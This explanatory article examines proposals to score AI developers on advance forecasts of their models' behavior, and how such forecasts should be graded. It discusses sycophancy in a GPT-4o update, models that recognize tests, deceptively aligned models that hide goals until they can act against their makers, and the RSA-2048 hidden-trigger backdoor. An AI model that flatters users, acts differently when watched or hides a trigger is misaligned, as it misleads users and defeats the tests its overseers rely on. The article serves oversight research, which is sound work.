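# Scoring AI developers on advance predictions of their own models' behavior

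## What would it mean to score a developer on its predictions?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. A more recent proposal would test the company too. Before seeing the results, the developer writes down how its model will behave, and a judge later grades the forecast against what the model did. Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), called such a test a prediction evaluation. Chan wrote the piece for GovAI, a research organization that works on AI policy. The motive is simple: a developer that cannot say in advance what its model will do is poorly placed to promise that the model is safe. (Researchers dispute whether a developer that *can* say so therefore understands its model, and that dispute is older than Chan's proposal.)

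### Testing the model

An evaluation is a test of a model with fixed tasks or prompts and a fixed way of grading the answers. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field's methods, says an evaluation should have a specific property to assess, a method for gathering evidence about it and a way to draw conclusions from that evidence. Five hundred chemistry questions with an answer key would qualify, but an afternoon of chatting with the model would not, even if the tester learned a lot from it.

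Evaluations can measure a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do when pushed, or its propensities, meaning what it tends to do in ordinary use. Grey and Segerie give the example of a model that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted; a test of its coding skill would not reveal that tendency. To measure a capability, testers try to get the best performance they can from the model through prompts, tools or extra training. This is called elicitation, and a low score may only mean that the testers did too little of it. Elicitation would distort a measurement of propensity, which is meant to capture how the model acts with an ordinary user.

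Propensities are also harder than capabilities to predict from general progress. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that more of a capability only helps with a task, while a propensity can be too weak or too strong. For example, a model with too little risk aversion and a model with too much will both choose badly between a sure $10 and a gamble. Someone who knows that a new model is stronger than the last can guess which way its mathematics scores will move, but has little basis for guessing whether it will flatter people more.

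### Why a tested model still surprises its maker

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Results on its standard tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. In wide use, the model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI began a full rollback on April 28, and later admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that none of its pre-launch evaluations had tracked sycophancy. A forecast would have helped only if someone had thought to ask for one about sycophancy.

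Tests can miss rare behaviors partly because they use far fewer prompts than a deployed model receives. If a behavior appears once in 100,000 replies, a test with 5,000 prompts will miss it about 95% of the time, while a service that sends 100 million replies a day will produce it about 1,000 times daily. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) puts the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more.

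Users also do things that no tester tried. Chan recalls that people got around GPT-4's safeguards shortly after its release, and that researchers discovered after GPT-3's release that prompting it to reason in steps made it much better at many tasks. Even the tests a developer does run can give unstable results. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) cites several examples, including a finding that subtle changes in prompt formatting shifted the accuracy of several open models by up to 76 percentage points.

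A model may also be able to tell a test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked the company's GPT-5.2 model to sort records of its own work into tests and real conversations. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. A model that can tell the difference could behave better in tests than in real use.

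All of these are problems of generalization, meaning how behavior in tested situations carries over to untested ones. Chan distinguishes between knowing what conditions the model will meet in the world and knowing how its behavior under those conditions will differ from its behavior in the tests. Prediction evaluations, as Chan designed them, address only the second. There is some evidence that generalization can be measured. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated models' tendencies on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and used them to predict behavior on tasks they had held back. This was a fairly easy case, because the researchers had induced the tendencies themselves, including a preference for red over blue.

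### Testing the developer

Nobody can test every situation, so whoever approves a release has to extrapolate from the tests that exist. Chan's procedure checks how well the developer extrapolates. Chan sets it in an imagined licensing regime, where a regulator must approve certain high-risk models before release. To illustrate the procedure, suppose a company called Alder has built a model that answers tax questions.

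1. Alder submits the model along with its initial evaluations. It asked the model 500 questions about income tax, and 2% of the answers cited a rule that does not exist.
2. The regulator builds a separate set of test evaluations, with the same category of task but more varied inputs. It writes ten batches of 100 questions: one batch on inheritance tax, one in Spanish, one from users who insist on a wrong answer, and so on.
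3. The regulator puts Alder's forecasters in a monitored room where they cannot run these tests on the model.
4. It gives them a detailed description of each batch.
5. The forecasters record an answer for each batch. Will more than 5% of the model's replies cite an invented rule, yes or no?
6. The regulator has the tests run and compares the forecasts with the results. Alder was right about eight batches out of ten.

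If Alder had done little better than chance, Chan would take that as evidence that Alder poorly understands how its model's behavior generalizes. The regulator might then demand more evaluations, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until Alder forecasts better. Chan doesn't say which response would be appropriate, and concedes that running a wider range of tests without forecasts may be a more straightforward way to gain confidence.

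### What the rules have to settle

Each step requires a decision, starting with who makes the predictions. Alder could send the engineers who trained the model or the team that evaluates it, and the score would reflect the abilities of whichever group it sent. Chan suggests that regulators and businesses that use models on a large scale could take the same test. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) proposes training a second model, which starts as a copy of the one under study, to forecast the original's behavior from a single record of its reasoning. With such a tool, Alder's staff could submit excellent forecasts without being able to explain any of them, so the rules must specify whether such tools are allowed.

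The regulator also has to decide what the forecasters may know and do. It could show them a general description of the batches, a few sample questions, or only some of Alder's initial results. It could also limit their time, their computing power and their access to the model. Access matters most, because forecasters who may query the model freely can write a hundred inheritance-tax questions of their own and report what happens, which is close to running the test. But Chan warns against limits so tight that nobody could forecast even a well-understood model.

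How much a judge can learn from a forecast depends on the form of the answer. Chan's example uses yes or no, but for Alder, a "yes" covers both a rate of 6% and a rate of 60%. A probability ("70% likely to exceed 5%") lets the forecasters say how sure they are, and over many forecasts the judge can check their calibration, that is, whether things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. A rate ("3% of replies") lets the judge measure how far off they were. Each form needs its own scoring formula. The direction of an error may matter too, since underestimating a dangerous capability can do more harm than overestimating it. But a regulator that punishes underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to overestimate everything. To counter this, Chan suggests grading the written reasoning as well as the answer.

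The developer also has to register its forecasts, which means recording them and the plan for scoring them, with a date, in a place where nobody can change them unnoticed. The plan has to be fixed too, because if Alder could later move its threshold from 5% to 15%, it could make several wrong answers count as right. Forecasts can be made after the results exist. Suppose the regulator runs the ten batches on Monday, seals the results, and collects Alder's forecasts on Tuesday. Those forecasts are outcome-blinded, because Alder fixed them before seeing the results, and how far they can be trusted depends on how secure the seal is.

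Either the developer or the regulator could run the tests. Chan notes that a developer that runs them might adjust the results to fit its forecasts. This could happen without outright fraud, because some of the tax model's answers will garble a real rule, and a grader at Alder who knows that the company forecast a low rate may be inclined to let those pass. Having the regulator run the tests removes that temptation, but it requires staff and equipment that Chan is unsure regulators have.

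Last, a developer's score should be compared with a baseline, a simple forecast that needs no insight. Coin flips would get at least eight out of ten right, as Alder did, about one time in eighteen. But suppose the model stayed under 5% on seven of the ten batches. Then someone who had seen Alder's initial result of 2% and answered "no" every time would have scored seven, so the evidence that Alder has any insight rests on a single batch. Williams and colleagues used a baseline that assumed every type of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Chan proposes a control group of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power went into training it.

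How hard a baseline is to beat depends on what the test measures. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which examines whether models' statements about themselves match their behavior, estimates how much of the measurable variation in results is specific to the individual model. The share was about 4% for capability questions, because models largely find the same subjects hard, and about 97% on one set of evaluations of models acting as agents. A developer could therefore forecast which subjects its model will find hard by looking at other companies' models, and a good score on that forecast would be weak evidence that it knows its own model well. Propensities look like a better thing to test developers on, at least where models differ as much as they did in those agent evaluations.

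### Three kinds of forecast

People use "predicting a model" for at least three different tasks, and a good record in one does not carry over to the others.

A developer may predict how a model will behave before training it. In January, Alder might announce that next year's model will pass an accountancy exam. Alder can't yet run or inspect that model, so it has to extend a trend from earlier models, and the forecast can fail because training went differently than planned. Apollo Research says a mature science of evaluations should be able to state how accurate such forecasts are.

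In Chan's procedure, a forecaster predicts how a finished model will do on a fixed set of questions, without having seen the results. The forecast can be checked within days. Predicting benchmark scores from a written description of the benchmark is the same kind of forecast. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had language models make such forecasts and found that exact scores were hard to predict, but the forecasts gave useful signals about which benchmarks would be harder.

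A forecast of behavior after release has to be right about the model's users as well as the model. Alder might predict that 40 in every 100,000 replies will cite an invented rule during the model's second and third weeks in use. A new tax law or a wave of Spanish-speaking users could change that rate while the model stays the same. This kind of forecast is the closest to what a regulator cares about, but nobody can grade it until the model is already out. Its score can inform the decision about Alder's next model but comes too late for the decision about this one.

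### Where the idea came from

In March 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's forum post *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* proposed evaluating how well developers understand their models, as well as how the models behave. It listed "prediction-based evaluation", with reservations, as one possible basis for such a test. In June 2023 the researcher Alex Turner proposed a strict version in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*. Developers would have to predict, without running their model and within a fixed tolerance, the probabilities it assigns to the next word or word fragment after prompts supplied by the government. Turner has since marked the post as no longer endorsed.

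Chan's proposal followed in April 2024 and credited Hubinger's post with briefly discussing the idea. On March 6, 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI researchers registered forecasts of how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways between 7 and 21 days after release. They revised the forecasts on April 20, after the release, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. The results were mixed. OpenAI described the work on June 16 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The research paper by Williams and colleagues cites Chan for the view that predicting a model's behavior before deployment is a natural benchmark of how well a lab understands it.

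## Does predicting a model show that its developer understands it?

The argument for grading developers began with a worry about deception. Evan Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* considers a model that tries to fool whatever tests people run on it. Such a model might be deceptively aligned, meaning that it has goals its makers would reject and behaves well only to hide them. Anyone testing its behavior would then have to outwit a capable model, which Hubinger suspects could be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive anyone. Researchers at Anthropic later showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that misbehavior they had planted in models could survive standard safety training and leave a false impression of safety.

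This problem affects tests of capability less. If a developer trains a model directly on a task, the training penalizes the model for holding back, so the model would struggle to hide what it can do. Training does not penalize a model for pretending to be well-behaved in the same way, because a good pretense scores as well as actual good behavior.

Hubinger therefore proposed examining whether the developer knows what sort of model it got and why it got that one. The more capable the model, the more understanding its developer would have to demonstrate. Hubinger said the standard should favor no method, so that a developer could rely on interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model), on a careful account of how training shaped the model, or on a method not yet invented. It should also require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. Hubinger doubted that anyone yet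 understood a model that well, which makes it hard to say how much understanding to require.

Forecasting easily meets the requirement about methods, since a judge can compare a forecast with the result without knowing how the developer made the forecast. It also has the right subject matter, because answering "will this model turn on its operators once it gets the chance?" requires a prediction. Hubinger's objections are about whether skill at forecasting is enough to show that a developer understands its model.

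### The case nobody can test

The dangerous case may be one that no tester can stage. Hubinger's example is a puzzle that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano built around RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone shown the primes could multiply them to check, but nobody has found them. (Recent AI research on cryptography did not break encryption based on numbers of this size either, according to a Financial Times report relayed in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).)

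Suppose a model does something terrible when its input contains the two prime factors of a particular huge number, and behaves perfectly otherwise. The model doesn't have to know the factors, because it can multiply any large numbers it sees and check the product against the huge number. Testers can't factor the number, so they can't write the triggering input, and the model passes every test. But as the forum post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* points out, the model will eventually behave badly in the world if someone factors the number and the factors become widely known. The primes stand in for any signal that testers can't fake but the model may one day encounter, such as solid evidence that nobody can switch it off anymore.

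Suppose Alder, the company with the tax model, might have trained either of two models. They give identical answers to every prompt the regulator could write, but one of them contains the trap. Alder forecasts good behavior on every batch and gets a perfect score whichever model it has, because the score depends only on answers to prompts that someone could write. If Alder's engineers had examined the model's internals and found the trap, their score would not have been any higher.

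The example is contrived, and Hubinger didn't claim that training was likely to produce such a model. But it shows that accuracy on testable cases can't by itself guarantee anything about an untestable one. The skill may still usually carry over, but Hubinger objects that nobody has given a good reason to think so.

A forecaster may also do well by knowing about text, even if they know nothing about the model. Language models learn by predicting text from the web, so someone who knows web text well can guess much of what the models will write. Alder's forecasters might correctly predict that the model will make more errors in Spanish than in English just from knowing that the web contains less Spanish writing about their country's taxes.

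A developer with enough money could skip even that and, as Hubinger notes, train a similar model to see what it does. The second model might give excellent forecasts, but Alder would understand neither model. It also wouldn't help with the trap, because it would behave just as well as the first until it saw the primes.

Hubinger also found gaps in other ways to measure understanding. In causal scrubbing, researchers state which parts of a model's computation produce a behavior, scramble the rest and check whether the behavior persists. The explanation that the whole model matters passes this test because it leaves nothing to scramble, but it explains nothing. In an auditing game, investigators look for differences or hidden traits in a set of models, which tests their tools more than any developer's understanding of its own model.

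In comments under the post, Hubinger suggested two things a developer might have to do. One was to remove an unwanted behavior purely by deleting training data, which would show that the developer knew what the model had learned from which data, though Hubinger conceded that retraining a large model each time would cost too much. The other was to explain exactly why every past failure happened, which could work if AI advances slowly enough for the early failures to be survivable. Whatever the method, Hubinger wanted guarantees about the worst case. A standard based on average performance over a narrow set of prompts would have much the same weakness as the behavioral tests it was meant to improve on.

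### Turner's stricter test

In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, Alex Turner tried to make the forecasts so exact that shortcuts would fail. A developer would have to predict, without running its model, the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) and their probabilities for government prompts such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". Each attempt would use fresh prompts.

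The judge would measure the errors on a logarithmic scale and average them over hundreds of prompts. The developer would pass if the average stayed within a fixed tolerance. Turner didn't give a formula, but a simple version takes the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities. If the model gives a token 30% and the developer predicted 28%, the error is about 0.07. If the developer predicted 10%, it is about 1.1. Prompts on sensitive matters, such as attempts to turn the model into an autonomous agent, could count for more.

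Turner also let developers use other AI systems for help only if they could predict those systems' outputs to the same standard. This would rule out training a near-identical model and copying its answers.

Turner acknowledged that the test was extremely strict. Passing it would probably take serious effort even for a model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the large models of the time had many thousands of times more. But asking only for the algorithm a model would write in a coding task seemed "way too easy" to Turner, who suggested that a regulator could begin with a loose tolerance and tighten it over the years.

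One reader pointed out that a developer could pass by correctly predicting that its model would do harm. Turner agreed that the test covered predictability and that other rules would have to cover safety. Another reader suggested that a developer could tune its model to be predictable on the test, which is a problem for any version of the scheme.

### What Turner conceded and what Turner kept

Hubinger replied under the post that the test wouldn't do what Turner wanted, and quoted the objections about transfer, web text and twins.

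Turner mostly disagreed. Turner argued that training was unlikely to produce anything like the RSA-2048 model, even if such a model could exist. Knowledge of web text would help a forecaster reduce error to a certain level, but reducing it further would require starting to understand the model. To predict token probabilities that precisely across many prompts, developers would have to represent the relevant parts of the model's inner workings, at least implicitly. The rule on helpers dealt with twins, though Turner admitted that it needed tightening, because someone can understand two systems separately without understanding them in combination.

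Hubinger answered that a guess of this kind, without strong evidence, couldn't justify labeling a model safe. A harder example is a superintelligent AI that has a hidden goal and predicts web text only because doing so serves that goal for now. It predicts text far better than any forecaster can, so the forecaster's best strategy is to build the best web-text predictor the rules allow and submit its output. This requires no understanding of how the AI actually works. The forecasts could keep improving until the AI sees a good opportunity to act against its makers, at which point they would be worthless.

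Turner's original post presented passing the test as sufficient to justify deploying a powerful model. After some days' thought, Turner accepted that passing was not enough, and in an edit dated June 26, 2023, recommended the test as one tool among several, alongside an indefinite ban on powerful models.

Turner still argued that precise prediction reveals something about a model's insides, because real language models are only loosely "predicting web text" and their exact probabilities should carry information about the computation that produced them. It was unclear how much information, since many different computations could produce roughly the same probabilities, and forecasts for 200 prompts might not narrow them down enough. So Turner suggested a harder variant, in which developers would forecast what the model does after someone has altered its internal activity, for instance by switching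 off some of its components. Statistics about web text would be of little use in making these forecasts.

Hubinger is right on the logical point, and Turner came to agree. They still disagreed about how much exact outputs reveal, which is an empirical question, and neither had a measurement to settle it.

Turner disowned the whole post on March 26, 2024, citing only a loss of belief in deceptive alignment. That removes much of the motive for such a strict test, but it isn't evidence that the test would fail. It also weakens Hubinger's main objection, which applies most strongly to a model that is waiting for a chance to misbehave. If models don't do that, the cases a regulator can test are a better guide to the cases it can't.

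### Failing can say more than passing

In a proposal published the following month, Chan argues more modestly that a developer that can't predict how its model will do on an additional set of tests probably can't predict how the model will behave in the real world either. Chan also counts a high score as evidence of understanding, but the claim about low scores is easier to defend. Hubinger's objections describe ways to pass without understanding, so they don't excuse a developer that fails. If someone could get a decent score from web text and common sense, a developer that does no better than chance should have to explain why.

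An example with invented numbers shows how the asymmetry works and when it disappears. Suppose a regulator initially thinks Alder is as likely to understand its model as not. On a moderately hard test, developers that understand their models pass 90% of the time, and the others pass 60% of the time with the help of shortcuts. On a very strict test like Turner's, developers that understand their models pass 10% of the time, and the others pass 1% of the time.

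| | Chance that Alder understands its model, if it passes | Chance that Alder understands its model, if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard test | 60% | 20% |
| Very strict test | 91% | 48% |

On the moderate test, a pass moves the regulator from 50% to only 60%, while a failure takes it down to 20%. On the strict test a failure means almost nothing, because nearly everyone fails. The asymmetry therefore comes from the difficulty of the test, and whoever sets the questions partly decides which result will be informative. (Even the 91% concerns understanding of the kind the test can detect, which need not include the trap.)

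A regulator with a moderate test can count a bad score against a developer's assurances about safety, but shouldn't accept a good score in place of other evidence for them. Chan gives reasons for caution about bad scores too. Forecasters may fail because they misjudged the test's setup. It's also possible that nobody can predict test results well, in which case failure would be weak evidence about any particular developer.

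### Does an explanation help anyone predict?

A low score counts against a developer only if understanding a model usually makes it easier to predict. Researchers have started to measure whether it does. They give a forecaster a model's answer to one question, ask how the model will answer an altered version of that question, and compare accuracy with and without an explanation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this difference in accuracy as a standard measure of an explanation's usefulness.

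Mayne, Kang and colleagues report the most encouraging result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted that model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. Across 7,000 such pairs, the explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model gave them.

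Accuracy was often high to begin with, so Mayne and colleagues also divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 78%, for example, is 8 points out of a possible 30, or about 27%. The models in the study ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

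Some explanations made predictions worse. In roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

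The predictors in that study were AI models, and people seem to benefit less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be luck. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some abandoned a correct prediction after reading a plausible detail that had no bearing on what the model would do next. AI judges in the same study gained about 15 to 30 points on average, so experiments that use AI predictors may overstate how much explanations help human forecasters.

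People also misread the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before answering. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted one sentence at a time from two models' written reasoning on simple arithmetic problems to see which later sentences changed. They then showed 80 people a sentence along with four earlier ones and asked which of the four would alter it if deleted. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one problem about a man running sprints, deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the later sentence, but deleting the sentence with all the figures did not. Participants with a background in AI did no better. All the participants had university degrees, but none had built the models, so a developer's own staff might do better.

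### Do tools that look inside the model help?

A developer can examine its model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, as well as what the model writes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools for reading activations improve predictions. They collected odd behaviors from ordinary use and altered the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30.

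They used such experiments to build 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and gave the probability that each claim was true, first without tools and then with each of three tools. One answers questions about the activations, another describes them in prose, and the third breaks them down into labeled features.

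The researchers scored the forecasts by how often a true claim received a higher probability than a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Opus scored 0.814 without any tool and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did no better with them either, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the tool that writes prose.

Karvonen and colleagues looked into why and found that the prose descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behavior, but almost never connected the two. Only 3 of the 479 true claims examined had a description stating that one caused the other. The same kinds of tools had done well in auditing games, where researchers train an artificial quirk into a model. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can spot it as out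 of place. In the naturally occurring cases, the cause was already in the prompt, and it was hard to tell that it affected the behavior.

On this task, a developer with these three tools would have forecast no better than an outsider who read the same conversations. This weakens the hope that forecasting scores will reward interpretability work. The tools may not yet provide much understanding, or they may provide a kind that this task doesn't require, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also excluded tools that intervene in a model's workings, because intervening comes close to running the test. It covered only behaviors that an edit to the prompt could switch on or off fairly cleanly, so Hubinger's hidden trap would not have qualified.

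Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior. The trained models became about as accurate as Opus, including on conversations from a new source. But a small model trained to predict another small model's behavior did as well as that model did after the same training, so the skill didn't seem to depend on inside knowledge. Training models to explain their behavior worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

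## How should the forecasts be scored?

Meteorologists worked out most of the mathematics of scoring forecasts, but they started badly. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of an experimental series of tornado forecasts in the United States had been correct. Because tornadoes are so rare, forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct even more often (Murphy, *The Finley Affair*, 1996).

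Chan's yes-or-no procedure has a similar weakness. Suppose Alder's forecasters think the Spanish batch has a 51% chance of exceeding the 5% limit and the batch from insistent users has a 99% chance. They have to write "yes" for both, so the judge never learns that they were guessing about the first and nearly sure of the second. The loss is worse for unlikely but serious behaviors, because a developer that sees a 1% chance of disaster and one that sees a 40% chance both write "no".

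Scoring forecasts by accuracy, with everything above 50% counted as a "yes", defeats the purpose of collecting probabilities. A forecaster who believes something is 70% likely expects to be right 70% of the time whether they write 51%, 70% or 100%, so they have no incentive to report 70%. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

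### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to write anything but what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to analyze the scoring system than the weather. The remedy was to take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square the result and average over all the forecasts:

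Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original version counted the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" separately, so its values are twice as large.)

A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but writes p. The penalty will be (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² otherwise, so the forecaster expects

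q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Nothing the forecaster writes can change the last term. The term before it is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

Squaring the distance between p and y removes an incentive to exaggerate. With the plain distance, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for writing 70% and only 0.30 for writing 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how badly an improper rule can mislead. They compared scoring rules on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed too closely, so the real errors were about 1.5 times as large as their spread suggested. Four proper rules gave the best scores to forecasts that widened the spread by factors of 1.6 to 2.4. Two improper rules gave the best scores to forecasts that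 cut it to a twentieth or a fiftieth, which amounts to claiming near certainty.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who was looking for a way to encourage accurate probability estimates in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992). The penalty depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

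The forecaster's expected penalty is now −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is (p − q) ÷ (p(1 − p)), which is negative below p = q and positive above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at p = q, so this rule is strictly proper too.

The two rules differ most on rare events. If Alder gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier penalty is 0.98. With a forecast of 0.1%, the penalty is 0.998, which is hardly different. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and the penalty is infinite if the event happens after a forecast of zero. The next table shows how much each kind of mistake adds to the penalty on average.

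| Mistake | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| True chance 50%, forecast 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| True chance 1%, forecast 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for underestimating a 1% danger by a factor of ten is less than a hundredth of the penalty for slightly misjudging a coin flip. The logarithmic score penalizes the two mistakes by similar amounts. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets a Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but has some skill at the coin flips gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10.

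That makes the logarithmic score the better choice for rare, serious misbehavior. Its drawback is that a single overconfident forecast can ruin a long record, and a forecast may look overconfident only because the grader made a mistake. Paleka and colleagues show that if a constant share of outcomes are mislabeled, forecasters can improve their logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities even when they believe them. A judge using this score should check whether the grader labeled surprising outcomes correctly, and might set a minimum forecast probability, such as 0.1%.

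### Why calibration isn't enough

A regulator might be tempted to check only the developer's calibration. Murphy had shown decades before writing about Finley, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), how to separate calibration from the rest of the Brier score. The judge first groups together all forecasts that gave the same probability. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

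- Reliability is the average of (how often the event happened in the forecast's group − the stated probability)². Despite the name, it measures miscalibration, so lower is better.
- Resolution is the average of (how often the event happened in the forecast's group − how often it happened overall)². It measures how far the forecaster separated the cases that happened from the cases that didn't.
- Uncertainty is the overall frequency times (1 − the overall frequency). It depends on the events alone.

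Suppose two developers forecast the same ten behaviors, and three occur. Developer A gave each of the ten a 30% chance. Developer B gave an 80% chance to each of the three that occurred and a 10% chance to each of the other seven.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Developer B | 0.019 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.019 |

A has a single group, in which the stated 30% matches the frequency exactly, so its reliability term is zero. That is also the overall frequency, so A's resolution is zero too. The frequencies in B's two groups were 100% and 0%. B was off by 0.2 on three forecasts and by 0.1 on seven, so its reliability term is (3 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.019. Its resolution is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) ÷ 10 = 0.21, the highest possible.

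Scoring calibration alone would put A first, although A's forecasts didn't help the regulator tell which three behaviors to worry about. B did better on the logarithmic score, as it did on the Brier score, with an average penalty of 0.14 compared with 0.61 for A. Good called the difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores the weight of evidence, because it shows how much more probable one forecaster made the actual results. B gave those results about 110 times the probability that A did.

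Paleka and colleagues describe a case where better forecasting makes calibration worse. One forecaster gives each of the 100 cardinals in a conclave a 1% chance of becoming pope, and is perfectly calibrated whoever wins. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Because one of the five wins, events given a 10% chance happened 20% of the time, and the more useful forecaster looks miscalibrated. A forecaster can even guarantee good long-run calibration whatever happens, a result that *Calibeating* (2022) calls classic and surprising.

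Murphy's split still helps a developer find out what went wrong. Siegert points out in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the reliability term is the amount by which the score would improve if the developer replaced each stated probability with the observed frequency in its group. A developer with poor reliability but good resolution can already separate more likely behaviors from less likely ones, so it only needs to adjust its probabilities. If it has no resolution, adjusting them won't help it make that distinction. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to strictly proper scores in general.

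With few forecasts, though, the split can overstate any developer's skill. If a developer gives ten different probabilities for ten behaviors, each group contains one forecast, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Resolution is then the highest possible, even if the developer picked the numbers at random. Grouping nearby probabilities reduces the problem, but each group then needs enough forecasts to give a meaningful frequency.

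### Forecasts of rates

A forecast such as "40 in every 100,000 replies will cite an invented rule" needs a different formula. Williams and colleagues used one that follows directly from the logarithmic score. They treated each reply as a separate event to which the forecaster had given the same probability p, and added up the penalties. If a grader marks K of N replies, the total, called the binomial negative log-likelihood, is

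penalty = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Dividing by N gives the average penalty per reply. The rule is proper, because the expected penalty is lowest when p is the true rate. But it penalizes errors in ways that a regulator might not expect. Suppose the grader marks 40 of 100,000 replies. Compared with a forecast of 40, a forecast of 20 adds 7.7 to the total penalty and a forecast of 80 adds 12.3. Forecasts of 4 and 400 add 56 and 269. Overestimating a rate by some factor is therefore penalized more than underestimating it by the same factor. Common behaviors also dominate the average, since misjudging a rate by a factor of two adds about 50 times as much penalty for a behavior that occurs 100 times in 100,000 replies as for one that occurs twice.

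Williams and colleagues said they cared mainly about large multiplicative errors, so they described most of their results with a ratio:

ratio error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual) and (actual ÷ forecast)

The ratio error is the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low, so forecasts of 20 and 80 both have a ratio error of 2 if the actual rate is 40. It is easy to understand and treats rare and common behaviors alike, but Williams and colleagues found it poorly suited to statistical testing and kept the log-likelihood for their registered comparisons.

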